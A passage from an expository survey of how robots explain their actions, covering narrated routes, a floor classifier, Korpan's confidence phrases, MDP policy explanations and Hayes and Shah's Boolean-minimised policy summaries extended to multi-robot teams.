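Zhu and colleagues introduce their system with the case of a user who wonders what went wrong, but they tested it in a simulator they chose because its actions do not fail. The test therefore did not show how the robot would narrate a failure, such as dropping a cup. The robot picked up and put down objects in a simulated kitchen, and the program produced a narration for each preference. The researchers report that higher specificity gave more words and that higher abstraction made the text "more human-like". No listeners rated the text, so the claim that it was more human-like is the researchers' own impression.

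### Recognising the floor

Selvaraj worked on the labels. CoBot relied on people nearby to tell it whether the elevator had reached the right floor, and his floor classifier was meant to let it work this out without them.

He photographed six floors from the spots where the robot stops after leaving the elevator. He used three images per floor for training and two for validation. Eighteen training images are very few for a neural network, so he started with seven layers that other researchers had trained on a large collection of photographs of places, and added two of his own. During training, the network compares pairs of images and learns to place those from the same floor close together and those from different floors far apart.

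For the test, Selvaraj collected five new images per floor while CoBot ran errands across several floors. The network classified all 30 correctly. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since a classifier that is wrong 5% of the time would still get 30 images right in about one test out of five. The test images were also taken at a similar time of day and in a similar setting to the training images, which he gives as one reason for the result. He did not consider the effect of people moving around, although a delivery robot would meet crowds outside elevators at lunchtime.

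His method for explaining the floor choice in words was less reliable. It mentioned objects in the important part of the image only if they also appeared in the training photographs of that floor. The list of objects from the second-floor training photographs was empty, so the robot could not give a reason for choosing that floor. In two images of the seventh floor, the object detector found nothing, so the robot could not explain its classification, even though it was correct.

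Selvaraj suggested other labels that a program could derive from the robot's data. It could count the people in each part of a route and label some parts crowded, or compare speeds with a threshold and label them fast or slow. These labels would help explain a late delivery more than the floor number does, but he built only the floor classifier.

### How sure the robot is

Korpan and colleagues' Why program uses the robot's current situation, its target and the ratings from its Advisors to answer three questions about a move: why the robot chose it, how sure it is, and why it did not do something else. The robot applies fixed rules before consulting the Advisors. If it can see an unobstructed target, it heads there, and if walls rule out every forward move, it waits. In both cases it reports that it is "highly confident". Otherwise the Advisors vote, and the program turns their scores into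 words.

The example with Greedy and Explorer has four Advisors in all. The fourth, Convey, favours places that the robot's earlier routes often crossed.

| Advisor | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| ElbowRoom | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Convey | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Explorer | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 |

Move 4 wins by a single point. To express how sure the robot is, the program calculates three numbers:

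G = 2p(1 − p), with p = C / 10n

T = (C − C̄) / σ

L = (0.5 − G) · T

C is the total for the chosen move and n the number of Advisors, so p is the share of the maximum possible score. C̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the totals for all moves. G is meant to measure agreement among the Advisors, with low values for strong agreement, and T measures how far the move stands out from the others. L combines the two into a level of confidence. Each number then falls into one of three intervals with a ready-made phrase:

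| Number | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | Above 0.45: "My reasons conflict" | 0.25 to 0.45: "I've only got a few reasons" | Up to 0.25: "I've got many reasons" |
| T | Up to 0.75: "don't really want" | 0.75 to 1.5: "somewhat want" | Above 1.5: "really want" |
| L | Up to 0.0375: "not" sure | 0.0375 to 0.375: "only somewhat" sure | Above 0.375: "really" sure |

For Move 4, p is 22/40, which makes G about 0.50. T is 0.66 and L is close to zero. The robot replies that it is not sure because its reasons conflict, and that it doesn't really want this move more than anything else.

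That answer fits the example, but G does not measure agreement. It depends only on the total score, so four Advisors that all rate a move 5.5 produce the same G as the divided Advisors in the table, and the robot would still report a conflict. The robot can also overstate its confidence. If all four Advisors rate one move 1 and the other three moves 0, G is 0.18, T is 1.5 and L is 0.48, so the robot would say it is "really" sure, with "many reasons", about a move that every Advisor rated 1 out of 10.

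To answer "Why not do something else?", the program looks for Advisors whose preferences for the two moves differ by more than 1 on the standardised scale. Greedy prefers Move 4 to Move 2 by 1.92, and Explorer prefers Move 2 by 2.22, while the other two Advisors' preferences differ by less than half a point. The program describes the difference in T, 0.38, as "slightly more". The robot answers that it considered Move 2 because it would lead somewhere new, but felt slightly more strongly about Move 4 because it leads closer to the target.

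Korpan and colleagues evaluated the program on a simulated office floor of 60 by 90 metres. The robot travelled to 230 destinations and made 107,902 decisions, 84,920 of them by Advisor vote. Each explanation took 2.5 milliseconds on average. The program produced 31,910 different answers to the "why" question, and a readability formula rated the text at about a sixth-grade level. Such formulas count letters, words and sentences, so they don't measure whether an answer makes sense. In one sample answer, the robot says it wants both to go to an area it has often visited and to go somewhere new. The answer accurately reflects two Advisors, but a companion may find it baffling.

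The robot was not sure in 55% of the decisions that the Advisors made, only somewhat sure in 43% and really sure in 2%. These percentages depend heavily on the cut-offs, which Korpan and colleagues call ad hoc. They looked through thousands of decisions, divided the values as seemed appropriate, and left tests with people for later. In simulation, the robot made an average of 469 decisions per destination, so an account of a whole trip would have to condense a lot.

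Korpan and colleagues suggest that the program could work with any robot controller if the Advisors ran alongside it and the program explained each move using the Advisors that agreed with that move. But the robot would then give reasons that played no part in its choice, and an office worker would have no way to tell.

Two of the researchers, Korpan and Epstein, later moved from explaining single decisions to explaining whole plans. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* compares how the robot and a person would each plan a path. *Plan Explanations that Exploit a Cognitive Spatial Model* (Korpan and Epstein, 2021) describes a later system in which the robot makes several plans, each with its own measure of quality, and can contrast the one it selects with the others.

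### What people still had to supply

For the kitchen robot, somebody had to choose the marks, enter their coordinates and write the templates. A new kitchen needs new versions of these, but not a new map of movable objects. A different robot also has to report the positions of its base and hands and the objects it perceives. Zhu and colleagues hoped that a program could eventually learn templates from ordinary text, but did not attempt this.

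Selvaraj's classifier learned to recognize floors from labelled photographs, so the robot no longer had to ask passers-by which floor it was on. To add a floor, someone has to take new pictures, enlarge the last layer of the network and retrain the network from scratch. The names of rooms and corridors still came from the hand-labelled map.

For the Why program, a programmer had to write a phrase for every Advisor and every size of move, such as "inch forward" for 0.2 metres. Adding a new kind of move means writing a new phrase and perhaps adjusting the cut-offs. Only Perera and Veloso's question-answering program learned wording from its users, and they could only teach it new names for operations and filters that a programmer had already written.

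## Answering questions about a controller

The Why program explains one move at a time, and the route and kitchen programs narrate a single task. None of them can tell a co-worker when the robot generally takes a certain action, which is the kind of question Hayes and Shah built their system to answer. The system records the controller at work, collects the states in which the robot takes that action, and looks for a short description that fits them.

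### Explaining one action in one state

Earlier research on policies addressed the narrower question of why an action is best in the current state. *Policy Explanation in Factored Markov Decision Processes* (Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues, 2008) concerns a training program for power-plant operators. The program uses a Markov decision process to find the right action in an emergency and corrects trainees who do something else. At first, an expert wrote all the explanations by hand. In *Integrating Probabilistic and Knowledge-Based Systems for Explanation Generation*, Elizalde, Sucar and colleagues report a trial with ten potential users, in which those who had received explanations did better when they later worked without the program's help.

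Each of the expert's explanations started from a *relevant variable*, the quantity that mattered most at that moment. For example, the operator should close the feed-water valve because the plant is not generating electricity, so the relevant variable is generation. To find this variable automatically, the program changes one variable at a time and checks how much the outlook changes:

relevance(X) = max V(s′) − min V(s′)

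V(s′) is the plant's expected total reward from state s′, where s′ ranges over the states that differ from the current one only in X. Suppose V(s′) ranges from 60 to 75 as drum pressure varies, and from 20 to 75 as the level of generation varies. The relevance is then 15 for pressure and 55 for generation, so the program picks generation. If two variables tie, it counts how many changes to each would alter the best action.

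In all ten test cases, the two rules together selected the same variable as the expert. Ten cases is a small sample, but guessing among four variables would usually match only two or three times. A template then combines the selected variable with the recommended action and some background knowledge, with more background for novices than for advanced operators.

The relevant variable tells a trainee where to look, but not what the action is supposed to achieve. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009), in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*, explain an action by the states it leads to. They write the value of a policy π from the current state s₀ as a sum:

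V(s₀) = Σ λ(s) · ρ(s)

Here ρ(s) is the reward in state s, and λ(s) is the expected number of visits to s, with later visits counting for less. A full list of these terms would prove that the action is best, but most of them contribute little. The program therefore sorts the terms by contribution and keeps the largest, stopping when the total would exceed the value of every other action even if all the omitted terms had the lowest possible reward.

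Suppose the terms are worth 6, 3 and 1, the lowest reward is 0, and the second-best action is worth 8. The first term alone falls short of 8, but the first two add up to 9, so the explanation leaves out the third. Khan and colleagues call the result a minimal sufficient explanation. In a program that advises students on courses, one or two of the four possible terms were enough in all 182 states they tried. In a program that helps people with dementia wash their hands, the explanations needed two to six of 19 terms. The explanations generally needed more terms when the second-best action was nearly as good as the best.

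The sentences are hard to read. One recommends a pair of courses because it is likely to lead to "CoursesCompleted = 6, TermNumber = Final about 0.86 times". Another tells a caregiver that doing nothing now will lead to a state without a prompt about 12.71 times. Because later visits are discounted, this number is smaller than any count the caregiver could make. The text also omits the rewards, so the reader cannot see the proof that justifies the choice of terms.

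Even so, students found the course explanations useful. Khan and colleagues showed 37 of them five recommendations each, three with explanations from the program and two with explanations from human advisors. In 71% of the 111 responses about the program's explanations, students said the extra information helped them decide. They disagreed at first with 26 recommendations, and the explanation changed their minds about nine of them. But only 11% found the program's explanations alone most convincing, while 32% chose the advisors' alone and 57% preferred both. Students also kept asking why the recommended courses were better than the ones they wanted, so the researchers extended the program to fill in the same terms for a second action.

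Both methods need a reward function and a model of what each action leads to, and a controller made of if-then rules usually has neither. The methods also explain only the current state, so a trainee learns why she should close the valve now, but not under what other conditions she should close it.

### Recording the controller at work

Hayes and Shah's method starts with a programmer annotating the robot's code to mark the functions that count as actions and the variables that describe the situation. When the robot calls a marked function, the system logs the call and the current values of those variables.

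Consider an invented robot that inspects parts arriving on a feed. It has a camera that detects parts and a range sensor that measures the distance to the nearest object. Its log might contain these five situations:

| Feed | Part detected | Range reading | Function called |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | No | 2.10 m | wait |
| On | No | 2.05 m | wait |
| On | Yes | 1.10 m | wait |
| On | Yes | 0.62 m | inspect |
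| Off | Yes | 0.60 m | wait |

The system builds a graph from such logs. Each state the robot has been in becomes a node, and each action becomes an arrow to the state that followed. Counting the arrows gives an estimate of what an action leads to:

P(s′ | s, a) ≈ N(s, a, s′) / N(s, a)

N(s, a) is the number of times the robot took action a in state s, and N(s, a, s′) is the number of those times that led to s′. If the robot waited 40 times in the third situation and the part came within reach on 30 of those occasions, the estimated probability of that outcome is 0.75. The graph is a partial copy of a Markov decision process, without the rewards.

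An annotation records which action the controller chose, regardless of how it made the choice, so the same procedure works for hand-written rules and for an uninterpretable neural network. However, the log contains only the variables that the programmer marked. If the robot skips inspections when its battery is low and the programmer has not marked the battery level, the log will show the robot sometimes inspecting and sometimes waiting in what looks like the same state, which is indistinguishable from random behaviour in the graph.

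### Yes-or-no tests with words attached

A co-worker probably does not want to hear about a range reading of 0.62 metres. The system translates such values with communicable predicates, its yes-or-no tests with ready-made phrases. The inspection robot could have three:

| Predicate | Test | Phrase if true | Phrase if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | The feed signal is on | "the feed is on" | "the feed is off" |
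| D | The camera has found a part | "I detect a part" | "I do not detect a part" |
| R | The range reading is below 0.8 m | "the part is within reach" | "the part is out of reach" |

A programmer has to write both the tests and the phrases, and the robot can use only those phrases. Its co-workers always hear "within reach" unless somebody writes another predicate that gives the distance, whereas CoBot's listeners could switch from room names to metres.

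Predicates also make the problem much smaller. The range sensor can return thousands of different readings, but three predicates divide all possible states into at most eight groups. In general, n predicates give at most 2ⁿ groups.

A predicate can go wrong when its phrase is more specific than its test. The test for R checks whether any object is within 0.8 metres, but its phrase is "the part is within reach". If a worker's hand is in front of the sensor, the phrase will be false even though the test came out true.

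### From question to reply

Hayes and Shah divide the work among four functions, each of which takes the result of the one before:

reply = compose(summarise(find(identify(question))))

1. The first function identifies the type of question and the action or condition it mentions. In "When do you inspect the part?", for example, the action is "inspect".
2. The second finds the matching states in the graph. For this question, they are the states in which the robot inspects parts.
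3. The third summarises these states as a short logical formula made of predicates.
4. The fourth replaces the predicates in the formula with their phrases and composes the reply.

With this division, a new type of question mainly needs a new way to find states. Most of the difficulty is in the summary, which must cover all the states that the second function found and exclude the others.

### Turning a state region into a sentence

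The program first writes each state as a row of bits, with 1 for a true predicate and 0 for a false one. With the bits in the order F, D, R, the robot inspects in state 111 and waits in states 000, 100, 110 and 011.

The system then needs a formula that is true for 111 and false for the other four. It uses *disjunctive normal form*, a list of clauses joined by "or", where each clause is a list of conditions joined by "and". Every state region has at least one such formula, because a program can write a separate clause for each row of bits. But for a region with 50 rows, this would produce a sentence with 50 clauses.

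Hayes and Shah shorten the formula with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm so that the robot's reply uses fewer words. The logician Willard Quine developed the method in 1952, and Edward McCluskey extended it for designing electronic circuits, where a shorter formula needs less equipment. *Minimization of Boolean Functions* (McCluskey, 1956) gives a rule for merging two rows. If they differ in exactly one position, a single row with a dash in that position can replace both. The dash means that the value there does not matter.

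Suppose a delivery robot has predicates for being at an elevator, finding the door shut and carrying a parcel, and it asks for help in rows 111 and 110. The two rows merge into 11–, so the answer is "I ask for help when I am at an elevator and the door is shut," with no mention of the parcel. Rows with dashes can merge again if their dashes are in the same places. When no more rows can merge, those that remain are the *prime implicants*, and the algorithm selects the smallest set of them that covers every required row.

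### Situations the robot has never been in

The inspection robot's log is missing three of the eight possible rows (101, 010 and 001), and the answer depends on how the program treats them.

If the program leaves unseen rows free, it can include or exclude each one, whichever gives the shorter formula. Row 111 can then merge with the unseen row 101 into 1–1, and the reply is "F and R", or "I inspect the part when the feed is on and the part is within reach." If unseen rows count as negative, 111 has nothing to merge with, and the reply becomes "F and D and R", which also requires the robot to detect a part.

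Both formulas fit everything in the log. They differ only on 101, where the feed is on and something is within reach, but the camera has not found a part. If the object is a worker's hand, she would like to know whether the robot will start inspecting it. The shorter reply implies that it will, and the longer one implies that it won't, although the robot has never been in that situation.

Leaving rows free is standard practice in circuit design. When the specification does not fix the output, for instance because a combination of inputs can never occur, McCluskey allows the designer to choose whichever value simplifies the circuit. But a combination may be missing from a robot's log only because nobody has watched the robot for long enough.

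The choice can be easy to overlook in the code. The Python program in Dick and Maupin's *Quine-McCluskey two-level logic minimization method* (2008) accepts the rows to include, the rows to exclude and the free rows. Cook writes in *Minimizing boolean expressions* that a user can specify just two of these sets and the program works out the third. Hayes and Shah pass their minimiser the rows to include and the rows to exclude. If their minimiser also works out the third set, unseen rows are free, and the inspection robot would give the shorter reply.

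Free rows can also lead to answers that contradict each other. Suppose a delivery robot's log has only two situations. The robot drives when the door is open and it has a parcel, and it waits when the door is shut and it has no parcel. "I drive when the door is open" and "I wait when I have no parcel" both fit this log and are as short as possible. But they give a co-worker conflicting predictions about what the robot will do when the door is open and it has no parcel.

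### A longer example, and the cost of exact answers

The question "When do you wait?" needs more than one clause. If unseen rows are free, the merging produces three prime implicants, and the crosses below show which of the robot's waiting states each one covers:

| Prime implicant | 000 | 100 | 110 | 011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–– (the feed is off) | × | | | × |
| –0– (I do not detect a part) | × | × | | |
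| ––0 (the part is out of reach) | × | × | × | |

Only "the part is out of reach" covers 110, and only "the feed is off" covers 011, so the formula needs both. Together they also cover 000 and 100, so the clause about detection is unnecessary. The robot replies, "I wait when the feed is off or the part is out of reach."

McCluskey prefers the formula with the fewest clauses and, among those, the one with the fewest conditions, but a person would not always find that formula simplest. He gives a function of three variables that is true unless all three have the same value. It has two shortest formulas, each with three clauses of two conditions, while a person would just say "when some of these are true, but not all". The two formulas share no clause, so a robot could give two very different answers about the same behaviour.

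Composing a sentence from an unambiguous formula can also introduce ambiguity. "I ask for help when I am at an elevator and the door is shut or my path is blocked" could mean that the robot asks for help whenever its path is blocked, or only when that happens at an elevator. Adding a second "when" before "my path" makes it clear that the robot asks for help at any blocked path.

A more serious problem is that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of predicates. Ten predicates allow 1,024 rows, and 20 allow more than a million. A short log does not necessarily reduce the work. If the robot has been in only 500 of those million situations and the program lets the rest count as either positive or negative, the algorithm still has to include almost all the rows when merging. If unseen rows count as negative, it only has to merge the positive ones, but the replies tend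 to be longer.

The alternative is an approximate method such as Espresso, which IBM and the University of California, Berkeley developed in the 1980s for circuit design. Espresso improves a formula step by step instead of listing every row, so it can handle dozens of variables, but it does not guarantee the shortest result. This works well for a robot's explanation because the formula still covers the required rows and avoids the forbidden ones, so a co-worker might hear an unnecessary clause but the answer is no less accurate.

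### "When do you…?"

The first type of question is about an action in general. The program searches the graph for the states in which the robot takes that action and treats the other observed states as the ones to exclude. This procedure produces the replies about inspecting and waiting.

The graph may show several actions for one state, either because the controller chooses at random or because the programmer left out a variable. The program then needs a rule for assigning the state to an action, such as choosing the most frequent one. This keeps the answer short but leaves out exceptions. If a robot stops for people in 90% of its visits to a state and drives on in the other 10%, a co-worker will hear only that it stops.

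### "Why didn't you…?"

The second type of question is why the robot did not take a certain action at a particular moment. The program compares the state at that moment with nearby states in which the robot does take the action and reports the difference.

Suppose the inspection robot is in state 110, with the feed on and a detected part 1.10 metres away, and someone asks why it didn't inspect the part. The nearest state in which it inspects is 111, which differs only in R, so the robot can reply that the part is out of reach. The program needs only the graph to compare these states, whereas Khan and colleagues needed rewards because they compared two actions by their expected results.

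Restricting the comparison to nearby states keeps the answer relevant. The same robot might also inspect finished products at another station, under different conditions. A complete answer to "When do you inspect?" would include those conditions, but a co-worker at the feed does not need to hear about them.

The answer is less reliable if the nearest example is far away. In 000, the feed is off, there is no part, and nothing is within reach. Any one of the three predicates is enough to tell this state from 111, so "because the feed is off" would be a valid difference. But the co-worker might switch on the feed and find that the robot still waits, as it does in 100. To avoid this, the program has to compare the inspecting states with all the nearby states in which the robot waits and report every missing condition.

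The graph also cannot justify the word "because" in these replies. Suppose a green lamp lights up whenever the feed is on, and a programmer has written a predicate for it. "Because the lamp is off" would separate the states just as well as "because the feed is off", even if the controller never reads the lamp. The Why program drew its reasons from the ratings that had determined the move. A program that only observes a controller has no access to what determines its actions, so it cannot tell a condition the controller uses from one that merely coincides with it.

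### "What will you do when…?"

In the third type of question, a person gives a condition and asks what action the robot takes. The program matches the words of the condition to predicates, using the same phrases that somebody wrote for the robot's answers. It then finds the states that satisfy the condition and checks which actions the robot takes in them.

If someone asks what the inspection robot will do when it detects a part, the relevant states are 111, 110 and 011. The robot inspects the part in the first state and waits in the other two, so the program has to summarise the states for each action separately. The robot could reply that it will inspect the part when the feed is on and the part is within reach, and wait when the feed is off or the part is out of reach.

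A condition may also match no state in the graph. The log has no state in which a detected part is out of reach while the feed is off (010), so a program that looks up states cannot predict what the robot will do. Yet the answer to "When do you wait?" was that the robot waits whenever the feed is off, which includes this case. The same log therefore seems to support a prediction when the co-worker asks about the action but not when she asks about the situation. The second result reflects the log more accurately, since the prediction came from a free row.

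### Answers that are too long

Some behaviour has no short description, so Hayes and Shah cap the number of clauses in the formula. If the formula exceeds the cap, the robot replies that there are "too many contexts to succinctly describe".

How unseen rows are treated affects how often this happens. If they count as negative, the inspection robot's answer about waiting grows from two clauses to three, with seven conditions in total: it waits when the feed is on and the part is out of reach; when it does not detect a part and the part is out of reach; and when the feed is off, it detects a part, and the part is within reach. With a cap of two clauses, a co-worker would hear the original answer in full but would get no description if unseen rows counted as negative.

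A cap on clauses limits length only roughly. One clause with ten conditions passes, though few people could remember it, while three clauses with one condition each may fail. When the program refuses to answer, it also withholds everything it has found, including the most common context, which might have been all the co-worker needed. A listener who received a long route narration could ask for a summary, but a shorter answer here would have to leave out some states or include some that do not belong.

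### Measuring what an answer gets wrong

An inexact description can err in two directions. It *overstates* the behaviour if it covers states in which the robot doesn't take the action, and *understates* it if it misses states in which the robot does. If T is the set of states in which the robot takes the action and C is the set that the description covers, a program can count both errors:

overstatement = number of states in C but not in T

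understatement = number of states in T but not in C

Such errors are unavoidable if the predicates are too coarse. Suppose the graph contains 40 states in which all three predicates are true but the range readings and weights differ. The robot inspects in 30 of them and waits in the other ten because the part is too heavy. All 40 have the same row of bits, so no formula made of F, D and R can separate them. "The feed is on and the part is within reach" wrongly includes the ten waiting states, while leaving the row out would omit the 30 inspecting states. A predicate for heavy parts would remove the error, but somebody first has to notice that it is missing.

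The two counts help with this because a high count for an answer shows the programmer where the vocabulary falls short. But they cover only states in the graph. Both counts are zero for the inspection robot's answer "F and R" over the five situations in its log, regardless of what the robot would do if a hand were in front of its sensor.

The counts also weight every state equally, but the consequences of an error depend on the question. If a co-worker asks when the robot stops for people, overstatement is more dangerous, because she may step in front of it expecting a stop that does not happen. If she asks when it moves its arm, understatement is more dangerous, because she may reach in when the arm could move.

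## How well policy answers worked, and what later systems changed

Hayes and Shah tested their system on three controllers and compared its descriptions with an expert's. One controller delivers parts on a 4×4 grid. It learned by trial and error and keeps what it learned in a table. Another uses a neural network to balance a pole on a moving cart. The last inspects parts on a conveyor and runs code that a programmer wrote by hand. (The inspection robot in the earlier examples is a simplified version of it.)

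| Task | Controller | Predicates | Possible rows of bits | Generated description compared with the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts delivery | Learned table | 9 | 512 | Nearly the same |
| Pole balancing | Neural network | 10 | 1,024 | Adds the position of the cart |
| Conveyor inspection | Hand-written code | 6 | 64 | Nearly the same |

The close match for the inspection robot is good evidence that the method works, because an expert can read the code to find the right answer. But it was also the easiest of the three cases. Hand-written code already consists of if-then tests, so a programmer can choose predicates that mirror them.

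The system observed 250 of the delivery robot's actions, so its log covered at most 250 of the 512 rows. Many of the missing rows are probably impossible, since a robot cannot be in two places at once, and on a grid of 16 squares a short log may well include everything important. For a robot with 8,000 states, like the ten-floor example earlier, a log of the same length would cover at most about 3% of them.

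The pole-balancing result is harder to interpret. The generated text mentions the cart's position, which the expert left out, but this does not make the text wrong. Nobody can read a rule out of a neural network, so the expert may simply have described how a sensible controller would balance a pole, by moving the cart towards the side where the pole is falling. The network may use the position, because in the usual version of this task it also fails if the cart runs off the track. Or the position may only have been correlated with the pole's tilt in the recorded runs. A programmer could test this by giving the network the same tilt and speeds with several cart positions and seeing whether its action changes.

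### A fault on the conveyor

Hayes and Shah also used the conveyor to show how the answers could help with a fault. Another robot places parts where the inspector cannot reach them, so the inspector does nothing. When asked why it did not inspect the part, the inspector says that the part is out of reach.

A co-worker who sees an idle inspector can learn from the answer that the problem is the part's position, when she might otherwise suspect the inspector's camera, the feed signal or the code. She can move the part closer to get the inspector working again, then correct the robot that put it there, without reading either robot's code.

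The co-worker still has to work out that the other robot is at fault, since the answer mentions only the inspector's reach. If the inspector measures distance with a sensor that gives wrong readings, it would give the same answer about a part right in front of it. Adjusting the other robot would then make matters worse, but the co-worker can usually see whether a part is within reach.

The test also used a fault that matched one of the predicates. If the inspector had stopped because of a low battery, as in the earlier example, the program might have had no difference to report.

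Hayes and Shah say that their system facilitates "fault diagnosis by non-experts", but they report no human participants. The conveyor test shows that the program can produce a useful answer, but it does not show whether an untrained person would find the fault by using it.

Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, tested a related kind of answer, in which a program uses a policy for a Markov decision process to explain why a robot takes one action instead of another. In a study with 100 participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the explanations improved people's understanding of the policies and their trust in them, and reduced mental effort. This is encouraging for "why didn't you" questions, although understanding a working policy is easier than finding out what is wrong with a faulty one.

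### Whether "because" gives a cause

As the green lamp example showed, the difference the inspector reports can be a coincidence. The program has not changed the distance to test whether the robot's action changes.

The best argument for these answers is that a listener can often test them. If a robot says it is waiting because a part is too far away, she can move the part closer. If the robot still waits, the answer was wrong or incomplete. This test takes a few seconds on a conveyor, but it would be unsafe if the question were why the robot did not stop for a person.

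A program with access to the controller could run the test instead. It would change one predicate at a time and check which action the controller chooses, much as Elizalde and colleagues' training program varied one quantity in the power plant. But the controller takes sensor readings as input, not predicates. To change "out of reach" to "within reach", the program has to set a new distance and make sure the camera image matches it. Otherwise it tests the controller on a situation that could never occur.

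### When the robot does not always do the same thing

Reporting only the most frequent action in each state can omit most of what the robot does there. If a robot waits in 40% of its visits to a state, drives forward in 35% and turns in 25%, the description will mention only waiting, although the robot does something else in 60% of its visits.

The graph already contains the counts needed to fix this. The program could add "usually" when an action is frequent but not certain, or give the percentage. Somebody would have to choose the cut-off for "usually", as Korpan and colleagues did for "really sure", but even a rough one would let a co-worker know that there are exceptions. To say when the exceptions occur, the program would need a predicate that separates them from the other cases, and there isn't one if the controller chooses at random.

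### Descriptions without hand-written predicates

The system's vocabulary also depends on whoever wrote the predicates. A person who knows the workplace can choose words that everyone there understands. But she has to guess in advance what people will ask about, and those predicates may not match what a learned controller responds to.

In *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019), an algorithm chooses the distinctions between states. It starts with a single group containing every state and repeatedly divides it by the features that score highest on a measure of importance. The result is an *Abstract Policy Graph*, in which each node is a group of states and each edge is an action with the probability that it leads from one group to another. In the pole example, such an algorithm could determine whether the cart's position matters.

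The algorithm needs the policy, a set of recorded transitions and a learned value function, which estimates the future reward from each state. Hand-written code like the conveyor inspector's normally has no value function. The algorithm also doesn't describe its splits in everyday language. Splitting at a cart speed of 0.4 metres per second works as a test, but someone still has to decide whether to call the faster side "moving quickly".

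CAPS ("comprehensible abstract policy summaries"), which McCalmon and colleagues published in 2022, also builds a graph of abstract states. According to *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it highlights the most important abstract states and describes each one in a sentence. A reader can see the whole policy at once, even if she does not yet know what to ask. A co-worker using Hayes and Shah's system has to ask about one action or condition at a time, and would probably never hear about behaviour she did not suspect.

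Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki also continued the work on single robots in *Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies* (2019). *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) combined a simple model of an agent's observed behaviour with a language model that writes the explanation.

### Situations outside the log

A longer log leaves fewer unseen states, but it may still miss rare situations. A programmer can use a simulator to put the robot into hundreds of situations without waiting for them to happen. The system then records the controller's actions as usual, which leaves fewer rows for the minimiser to fill in.

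This works only for situations that the simulator contains. If nobody has modelled a worker's hand in front of the range sensor, running more simulated inspections will not show how the robot responds to one. A programmer could also feed sensor readings directly to the controller to learn which action it would choose, without simulating any movement, but she would still have to think of the hand first.

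Gaps in the log matter most when a controller is supposed to protect people. In a master's thesis, Iucci (2021) applied Hayes and Shah's technique to a reinforcement learning algorithm at the core of a risk mitigation module for robots that work with people. If such a module explains when the robot slows down, a co-worker may rely on that explanation in an unusual situation that the log doesn't cover.

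### Several robots at once

Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, extended the method to teams of robots. In their main example, a drone and two ground vehicles must rescue a victim, put out a fire and remove an obstacle. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle, removing the obstacle takes both ground vehicles, and any robot can fight the fire.

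Six predicates record whether a robot has detected or completed each task. Each predicate applies separately to each of the three robots, so the team has 18 in all, which allow 262,144 rows of bits. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm can still handle this many, but every additional robot multiplies the number of rows by 64. In a search-and-rescue test with four robots, the algorithm found no answer within an hour.

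The first version followed Hayes and Shah closely, and its answers were poor. For "When does the drone rescue the victim?", it replied that the drone does so when it detects the victim and the first ground vehicle does not detect the fire, or when it detects the victim and that vehicle does not detect the obstacle. Together, these clauses exclude only the case in which the vehicle detects both the fire and the obstacle. That condition may well separate the states in the log, but it has nothing to do with how the robots carry out a rescue. The answer also omits what a listener most needs to know, that the drone cannot rescue the victim alone. The algorithm had picked out an irrelevant condition in practice, as in the invented example of the lamp that happens to light up with the feed.

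Boggess and colleagues therefore added *relevancy filters*. Before minimisation, the program uses knowledge about the tasks to select the robots, predicates and combinations of actions that matter for the question. For the rescue, it keeps all three robots but only the two predicates about the victim, which reduces 18 variables to six and 262,144 rows to 64. A filtered answer would be that the drone rescues the victim when it and one of the ground vehicles both detect the victim.

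The filters also made the program much faster. These are the results for "when" questions, with a limit of one hour for each answer:

| Task | Robots | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 0.07 seconds, 4 clauses | 0.001 seconds, 4 clauses |
| Search and rescue | 5 | No answer within an hour | 0.07 seconds, 10 clauses |
| Warehouse | 4 | 3.3 seconds, 12 clauses | 0.08 seconds, 5 clauses |
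| Warehouse | 19 | No answer within an hour | 3.9 seconds, 7 clauses |
| Collecting food | 4 | 3.6 seconds, 10 clauses | 0.001 seconds, 2 clauses |
| Collecting food | 9 | No answer within an hour | 0.2 seconds, 2 clauses |

However, somebody has to tell the program in advance which tasks need which robots, which is part of what the listener wants to find out. The filtering can also hide faults. The program counts a state as a rescue only if the robots take one of the required combinations of actions there. If the drone has learned badly and sometimes attempts a rescue on its own, the answer would leave out those attempts, and a programmer looking for the fault would get a description of how rescues are supposed to work.

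The filtered answers to "what" questions have a similar problem. Without filters, the program replied that when the drone detects the victim, it can rescue the victim, move or wait. With filters, it named only the most likely relevant action, rescuing the victim. The filtered answer is shorter and more useful for predicting the next move, and "most likely" hints at exceptions, but it doesn't tell the listener that the drone sometimes waits.

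### What people got right

In an online study, 116 people answered multiple-choice questions about search-and-rescue teams, six with filtered explanations and six with unfiltered ones. They averaged 5.2 correct answers with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. They also rated the filtered explanations higher on all seven measures, including understanding, satisfaction and trust.

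The lower score suggests that the unfiltered explanations did not help at all. In the published sample questions, "when" and "why not" questions have yes-or-no answers, and the "what" question offers five actions and "I don't know". If all the questions had this format, someone who guessed every time would get about 2.4 out of six.

Hayes and Shah's original answers may be more useful than those in the study, which used a simple adaptation of their single-robot system for several robots that have to cooperate. The result mainly shows that a correct minimisation is not enough if the program minimises over the wrong variables.

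Boggess and colleagues also generated summaries of what a team was most likely to do from start to finish. The probability of a path through the graph is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The program gives each step with probability p a length:

length = −log p

It then looks for the shortest path, which is also the most probable one because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. A chart shows which robots complete each task along that path, and in what order. Participants answered an average of 1.8 out of two questions correctly with these charts, compared with 0.9 with animations of the same path. Their ratings suggest that they liked the two about equally, though.

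The most probable path can still be rare. In the search-and-rescue case with five robots, this path contained 24 states. If each of the 23 steps between them had a probability of 0.9, the robots would follow the whole path in only about 9% of runs.

### Robots without a shared clock

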